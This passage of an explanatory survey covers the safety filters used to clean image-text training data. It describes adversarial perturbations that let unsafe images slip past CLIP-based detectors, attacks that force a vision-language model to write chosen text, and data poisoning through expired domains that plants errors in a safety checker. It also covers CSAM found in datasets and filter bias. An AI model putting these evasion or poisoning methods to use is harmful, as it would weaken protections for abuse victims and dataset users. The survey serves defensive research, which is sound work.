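A pipeline that checks captions against images also needs protection from altered captions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applied adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder and improved its accuracy on altered text. It did not study attacks that alter an image and its text together, which someone who controls a web page could attempt.

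### A guarantee instead of a test

All the robust accuracies so far depend on the attack that researchers happened to use. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the verdict. LipSim, a network for measuring how similar two images are, is built on such a proof. Its developers trained it to imitate DreamSim, the three-encoder model from the earlier tests, but limited it to functions that satisfy

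$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The embedding cannot move further than the image does. Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, whereas the budgets above limit the largest single change.

For a nearest-image detector, this limit leads directly to a certificate. Let $d_u$ be the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest unsafe reference, and $d_s$ the distance to the nearest safe one. If $d_u$ is smaller, the verdict is "unsafe". A perturbation of length $\rho$ can raise $d_u$ by at most $\rho$ and lower $d_s$ by at most $\rho$, so the verdict cannot change as long as

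$$\rho < \frac{d_s - d_u}{2}.$$

With $d_u = 0.5$ and $d_s = 1.3$, no perturbation shorter than 0.4 can get the image passed, whatever method the attacker uses.

That is a very small perturbation. If all embeddings have length 1, two of them are never more than 2 apart, and the certificate can't cover any perturbation longer than 1. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by 8/255 gives a length of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2 .$$

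A perturbation of length 1 changes each pixel value by only about 0.7/255 when spread evenly. The proof therefore doesn't cover attacks at 8/255, and LipSim resisted them poorly. In the three-class NSFW test by Croce and colleagues, a version fine-tuned for robustness recognised 65.8% of unaltered unsafe images and 26.2% of attacked ones. It labelled 21.6% of the unaltered unsafe images as safe.

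LipSim's low accuracy on unaltered images probably comes from the same limit that provides its guarantee. Each of its layers is built to restrict how much small differences can be amplified, so it cannot greatly amplify those that matter for a picture's meaning, as ordinary networks can. Croce and colleagues suggest that this simpler architecture may explain the lower accuracy. For now, an encoder with no guarantee withstands the known attacks much better than LipSim and is also the better detector.

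### Changes that the budget doesn't cover

The FARE encoder's accuracy on ImageNet was 42.3% when attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255, but only 23.4% when the limit was 4/255. At choosing the more similar picture, it scored 74.3% against attacks with the 4/255 limit and 66.1% against attacks that instead limited the perturbation's total length to 3. The encoder was trained only against attacks with a per-pixel limit, so some of its protection carried over to the other kind.

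Everyday edits can change pixels by far more than such budgets allow. Cropping a photograph so that its contents shift by one pixel can change a value at the border between a black and a white area by the full range, about 32 times the 8/255 limit. An encoder may well handle this shift correctly, since the picture looks the same, but tests with small perturbations don't measure whether it does. They also don't measure how it handles a painted version, a collage or an explicit detail in a crowded scene. A robust encoder still summarises the whole picture in one vector, so there is no reason to expect it to solve the dilution problem. Perceptual hash matching remains more suitable for detecting known illegal images that someone has resized or compressed.

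New kinds of content are a separate risk. Croce and colleagues took their reference and test images from the same public NSFW dataset, so a test image was likely to have a fairly similar reference. Pictures from a new image generator may have no similar reference. Unlike adversarial training, adding labelled examples to the pool would help with this problem.

### A fine-tuned VLM

Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA, called PerspectiveVision, to follow a written policy. They report an average robust accuracy of 95.2%, but this again includes random noise. The average for the three real attacks alone is 94.1%. The smaller budget and the different way of counting images also make these results hard to compare with those for FARE.

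Qu and colleagues do not describe any attack adapted to PerspectiveVision. They reused the attacks and settings from their tests of other VLMs, with at most 100 steps per image. *Robust CLIP* shows that a short attack can make a VLM look more robust than it is. Attacks that changed images by up to 2/255 made LLaVA write a particular sentence in 59.3% of cases after 500 steps and in every case after 10,000. Changing a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" may need fewer steps than forcing an exact sentence, but 100 steps are too few to establish that a VLM is robust.

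A direct attack on the image encoder, like the one Croce and colleagues used, would be a better test. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged when they fine-tune a VLM of this type. If Qu and colleagues also left it unchanged, an attacker can shift the embeddings PerspectiveVision receives as easily as before, and training on a safety policy can't restore information that the embedding has lost.

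There is stronger evidence for replacing the encoder. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none of 150 attempts to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence succeeded, even after 10,000 steps, while all 150 succeeded with ordinary CLIP. LLaVA needed no retraining, but its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 on unaltered images. Attacks at 4/255 meant only to make its answers worse reduced the score to 26.3 with FARE and 1.0 with ordinary CLIP. So the robust encoder stopped attackers from choosing LLaVA's exact words, but they could still make many answers wrong.

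Wang and colleagues also trained the whole VLM on perturbed images while it learned to answer questions. This made the model more robust when they started from ΔCLIP, but it collapsed completely when they started from ordinary CLIP, which suggests that a robust VLM has to begin with a robust encoder.

### Moving unsafe images in the embedding space

Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP on matching safe and unsafe images and captions, so that the embedding of an unsafe item moves towards that of its safe counterpart. A search for an explicit phrase then tends to return harmless images, and an image generator that uses the fine-tuned text encoder tends to produce harmless images when given such a phrase.

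Forcing each unsafe item towards one fixed safe counterpart can damage the rest of the embedding space, because that counterpart may be far from the item's original position. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) instead moves unsafe items to the closest suitable safe ones. It reports 8% better performance than earlier methods of this kind on tasks without task-specific training, with comparable safety.

Safe-CLIP is counterproductive for a detector because it trains the encoder to move nude images towards safe ones, which is also what an attacker tries to do. FARE, by contrast, trains the encoder to keep a perturbed nude image close to other nude images. If Safe-CLIP worked perfectly, an explicit photograph and its harmless counterpart would have the same embedding, and no classifier head could tell them apart. Its training also doesn't use worst-case perturbations, so there is no reason to expect it to resist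 them. A developer could use Safe-CLIP in a search engine or image generator to limit the harm from images that a filter missed, but the filter itself needs an encoder that keeps safe and unsafe images apart.

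## What filter errors do to training data and to the models trained on it

When a filter runs over billions of images, small error rates affect very large numbers of them. As an illustration, take a dataset of 5.8 billion images, about the size of LAION-5B, and assume that 3% are unsafe. The error rates that Croce and colleagues measured without an attack would then have these effects:

| Detector | Unsafe images missed | Safe images removed |
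|---|---|---|
| LAION's | 0.4%, or 0.7 million | 1.8%, or 101 million |
| LAION's combined with the robust one | 0.2%, or 0.35 million | 10.4%, or 585 million |

These figures are rough. At these rates, LAION's detector would have flagged about 4.7% of LAION-5B, but it flagged only about 3%. Either fewer than 3% of the images are unsafe (about 1.3% would explain the difference), or the detector makes fewer false positives on ordinary web images than it did in the test. The estimate of missed images may well be too low, because the test consisted mostly of clear cases. If the detector missed 5% of the unsafe images instead of 0.4%, 8.7 million would remain.

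An attacker can influence a model with far fewer images than the 700,000 that the filter misses by accident. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) changed how a CLIP model classified a chosen picture by replacing 1,000 of its roughly 400 million training images. If the effect depends on the share of images replaced rather than the number, it would take about 14,500 in a dataset of 5.8 billion. An attacker needs fewer images because they all push the model in one direction, while accidental misses are spread over many subjects.

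### Harm to the people shown and legal risk

Everyone who downloads a dataset makes another copy of the images its filter missed. For victims of child sexual abuse, these copies keep pictures of the abuse circulating for longer. Copying can harm adults too, because web crawls collect intimate pictures that someone published without the subject's consent. An NSFW detector does not detect consent, so a dataset builder who keeps legal pornography will probably keep some of these pictures.

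LAION published links to images, but a user who downloads the images takes on the legal risk of holding them. The Stanford report on LAION-5B, which 404 Media quotes, concluded that anyone with a downloaded copy of the dataset, even one made in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. An error in one organisation's filter can therefore put many others at risk.

Filter errors can also affect people who use the data. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google suspended the accounts of a mobile app developer who had uploaded a widely used AI dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. The developer reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but was locked out of the accounts for months.

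Scanning for illegal images with a loose threshold reduces this risk but creates work for the people who handle the reports. In 2025, Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected CSAM files in its AI training data, removed them before training, and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes an NCMEC official who called the reports "inactionable" because Amazon said almost nothing about where the images came from. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected CSAM. NCMEC received very few AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon, but those contained enough detail to pass on to the police.

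Amazon's reports also misled the public. In the first half of 2025, they made up 380,000 of the 485,000 reports that NCMEC counted as related to generative AI. None of them concerned an AI-generated image, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. They came from hash matches in training data, many of them false, and included neither the files nor the hashes. Newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence that AI-generated abuse images had surged. False reports also take up investigators' time, whereas a dataset builder loses very little by discarding a harmless picture.

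### Whether filtering stops a model from producing the images

Filtering training data changes what an image generator tends to produce. OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which OpenAI had removed the images flagged by its violence and nudity classifiers. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it.

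But a model that produces less explicit content may still be able to produce it. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.x without images that had high NSFW scores, and researchers still found that it could generate explicit content, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Many explicit images with lower scores may have remained in the training data.

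An image generator can also combine things it learned from separate pictures. A model trained on both ordinary photographs of children and adult pornography may produce abuse images without having seen one. Hash matching protects victims by removing known CSAM, but it can't prevent such combinations. Thorn and other organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

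Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding images of children, using image-caption pairs that people had labelled. The best method combined a VLM with a search for words in the caption. It found 93.9% of the images of children but also flagged 35% of the other images. They then used this method to filter two datasets and trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. The filter performed less well on the larger dataset of 34.3 million images, where it missed an estimated 519,000 images of children.

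Because CSAM is illegal to create, the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They asked people to judge whether the generated images showed one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n .$$

The model trained on the smaller filtered dataset needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of producing the image, which means that about 23% of single attempts succeeded. The model trained on the larger dataset needed 9, so the filter made the image only slightly harder to produce.

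The filter also changed how the models depicted children. In images that raters accepted as showing a child with glasses, the children generated by the filtered models looked more than seven years older than those generated by the unfiltered models. This may be because the detector missed teenagers more often than small children. The images a filter misses are not a random sample, so a model can learn a distorted version of the subject from them.

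Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. When Creţu and colleagues did this with new images of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Even a perfect filter would not prevent this. They showed this with a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was finished, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them.

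This conclusion seems right for published weights, but the evidence on private models is weaker. A child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than the content the filter is meant to prevent, and companies usually combine filtering with other safeguards. Images of children also made up about 2% of the larger dataset after filtering. In the 5.8-billion-image illustration, the 0.7 million unsafe images that LAION's detector missed would be about 0.01% of what remained. That is a much smaller share than in the experiment but a larger number of images, and the experiment doesn't show whether share or number determines what a model learns.

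A broader filter can do more to stop prompts from producing unwanted content. OpenAI's researchers removed all images of people from a training set and could not get a model trained on the remaining images to generate a person. Creţu and colleagues point out that such a model is far less versatile than any existing commercial or open model.

### Images planted on purpose

Outsiders can influence a web dataset because its publisher doesn't control the websites it draws on. A dataset of links fixes each image's address and caption, but the website's owner can replace the picture at any time, and anyone can buy the domain name if it expires. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, for $60 a year, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They point to a similar weakness in datasets built from copies of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes these copies on a predictable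 schedule, so someone can time a malicious edit to be copied before moderators revert it.

To measure the effect on a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced images, but not captions, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained CLIP on it. With 1,000 replaced images, they made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong class in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety checker classify a chosen picture as NSFW, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Someone who alters an encoder's training data could therefore plant an error in a safety filter that others later build with that encoder.

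Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this to a real dataset. They looked for websites that had changed both their owner and their images since the dataset's release. Among Conceptual Captions websites hosting more than ten images, they found only one, which showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within a year, but none of the several thousand websites they checked seemed malicious. A small attack could still easily go unnoticed among so many harmless changes.

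Stored hashes protect against later replacement of images. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each image, and users discard any download whose hash differs. LAION did this for LAION-5B in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' study. The method also rejects many images that a website has only recompressed or resized. It would presumably have rejected at least the 183 million changed images in LAION-400M, about 45% of that dataset. It also works only if users check the hashes. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but almost none of the third-party download programs checked them.

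A hash can't show whether the original image was acceptable. LAION computed its hashes more than a year after it began collecting images, so any image swapped in before then would also match its hash. COYO-700M, another large dataset, took nearly a year to collect. Carlini and colleagues found that on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

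An adversarial perturbation adds to this risk only at certain stages. The following table assumes that the publisher scores each image once, soon after collecting it, and computes the hashes later:

| When the explicit image appears online | Without a perturbation | With a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the publisher scores the images | the detector usually flags it | the detector may pass it, and the hash later confirms it |
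| After scoring but before hashing | it keeps the old image's safe score, and the hash confirms it | the same |
| After hashing | the hash check rejects it | the same |

In the middle row, the attacker doesn't need a perturbation because the stored score belongs to a different picture. Users can reduce that risk by running the detector again on the images they download, but a perturbation may then mislead the detector. A robust encoder would therefore be most useful when the publisher first scores the images and when users rescore them.

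If the hidden image enters the training set, an image generator will probably learn what a person sees in it, since the perturbation barely changes the pixels. Even a thousand hidden images would hardly change how much explicit material the model trains on, because they would add only 0.14% to the 700,000 accidental misses. They could matter more if they all linked the same name or phrase to explicit content, because Carlini and colleagues needed no more than a thousand images to change how CLIP classified a chosen picture. But their experiment didn't require the replacement images to get past an NSFW filter, so it doesn't show whether the two methods would work together.

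### How removing safe images changes the data

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose filter thresholds that would remove nearly all violent and sexual images, even if that meant removing many safe ones too. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

The removals affected women more than men. In the captions that remained, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. The generated images changed much more for at least one prompt, "a ceo". The model trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost no women. Losses of women may have been larger in some kinds of pictures than the average over all captions shows, or the model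 may amplify an imbalance in its data.

OpenAI suggests that web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may be biased. An audit by Leu and colleagues also supports the second explanation. It found that LAION's detector flagged everyday photographs of women more than six times as often as those of men.

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. It trained a small classifier on CLIP embeddings to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image $x$ the weight

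$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} .$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, as if it appeared four times. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad categories instead of learning exactly which images the filters reject. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1%.

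The weights can't restore a kind of picture that the filters removed completely. They may also encourage the model to memorise the pictures that remain, since OpenAI found in the same project that the training images its models reproduced all had many near-copies in the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that making the filters less selective for that model enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

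The check that compares images with their captions also changes who appears in a dataset, although it isn't a safety filter. *Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's version to 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity. The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender of the person in about 11,000 images with one face. Before the check, there were 42.1% more images of men than of women; afterwards, 63.9% more. A second method, based on CLIP embeddings, showed a smaller increase, from about 26% to 39%.

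Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people also passed the check less often than captions with other identity terms. Images of women over 20 passed less often than images of men of the same age, but images of boys passed less often than images of girls. The check also favoured Western websites and English captions, which made up 35.5% of a sample before the check and would have made up about 57% afterwards.

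The paper calls this pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already rare often lost a larger share of their images, though this did not hold for every group. When the researchers grouped faces by race, again using CLIP embeddings, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often. These group labels are software estimates, and some differences may arise because certain websites write better alt-text, but the effect on the dataset is the same whatever the cause.

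Two filters in a row can add to each other's effects. If a dataset lost women at the rate OpenAI reported and then at the rate the DataComp audit found with Amazon's software, the ratio of women to men would fall by about 21%:

$$1 - \frac{0.86}{0.94} \times \frac{1.421}{1.639} \approx 0.21 .$$

Such losses may not show up in overall quality scores. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, removing images of children rarely caused a significant change in a standard measure of image quality. Yet the filtered models drew older women for the prompt "mother", and the one trained on the larger dataset had more trouble with "playground". Filters with fewer false positives corrected some of these effects but caused new ones, so part of the damage came from removing images of children, even when the filter identified them correctly. To find such losses, developers have to test the affected subjects one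 by one.

### Making a filter remove chosen images

An attacker can also use a filter to keep particular safe images out of a dataset. Croce and colleagues perturbed safe images so that LAION's detector rejected most of them, and photographers could use the same method to keep their own pictures out of training data. Removing images of a political movement or a company's products would be much harder, because unaltered copies of those images on other websites would still pass the filter.

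In Carlini and colleagues' second test, the attacker instead leaves the chosen picture unchanged and alters the encoder's training data, so a filter that uses the encoder may flag every copy of the picture. But the attacker has to do this before the encoder is trained, and can affect only filters that use that encoder. Filters built on OpenAI's original CLIP, such as LAION's detector, are no longer open to this attack because that model's training is complete. The test also targeted only single pictures, so it doesn't show that an attacker could remove a whole subject.

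Either attack would do little damage to a model if the dataset contained many similar pictures. The damage could be greater for rare subjects, which may have only a few hundred images. Auditors would probably not notice the attack, because filters already remove millions of harmless images by mistake and most publishers don't release lists of what they removed.

### Illegal images in a detector's training data

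A dataset for training nudity detectors contains mostly explicit pictures, so it is more likely than an ordinary one to include CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection used image matching and manual review to examine the NudeNet dataset, which has more than 700,000 images. It found nearly 680, about one in 1,000, that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material showing minors. In LAION-5B, the known links make up about one in 79,000 of the images that scored above 0.45. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because LAION searched only for exact hash matches and did not inspect the images itself. The true number in NudeNet is probably higher, since the Centre did not search for material it didn't already know.

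The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. The Centre looked at 50 of the academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the trained classifier or model. Projects that used only the trained model did not need to store the illegal images, but their work still depended on those images. The Centre sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the site no longer offers the images, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

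These images probably had little effect on the detector's accuracy because they made up a small share of the training data. The main harm is to the victims, whose pictures researchers copied for years while trying to build safety tools. The Centre recommends that dataset distributors and users check for such material, that distributors give users a way to report it, and that university ethics boards ask where a project's data comes from.

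Ordinary errors can also get into a detector's training data, for example when a developer labels images by CLIP similarity, as LAION did. To find unsafe images that its classifier tended to pass, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those. This improves the detector on the kinds of unsafe image it tends to miss, but the search can find only misses that resemble known ones.
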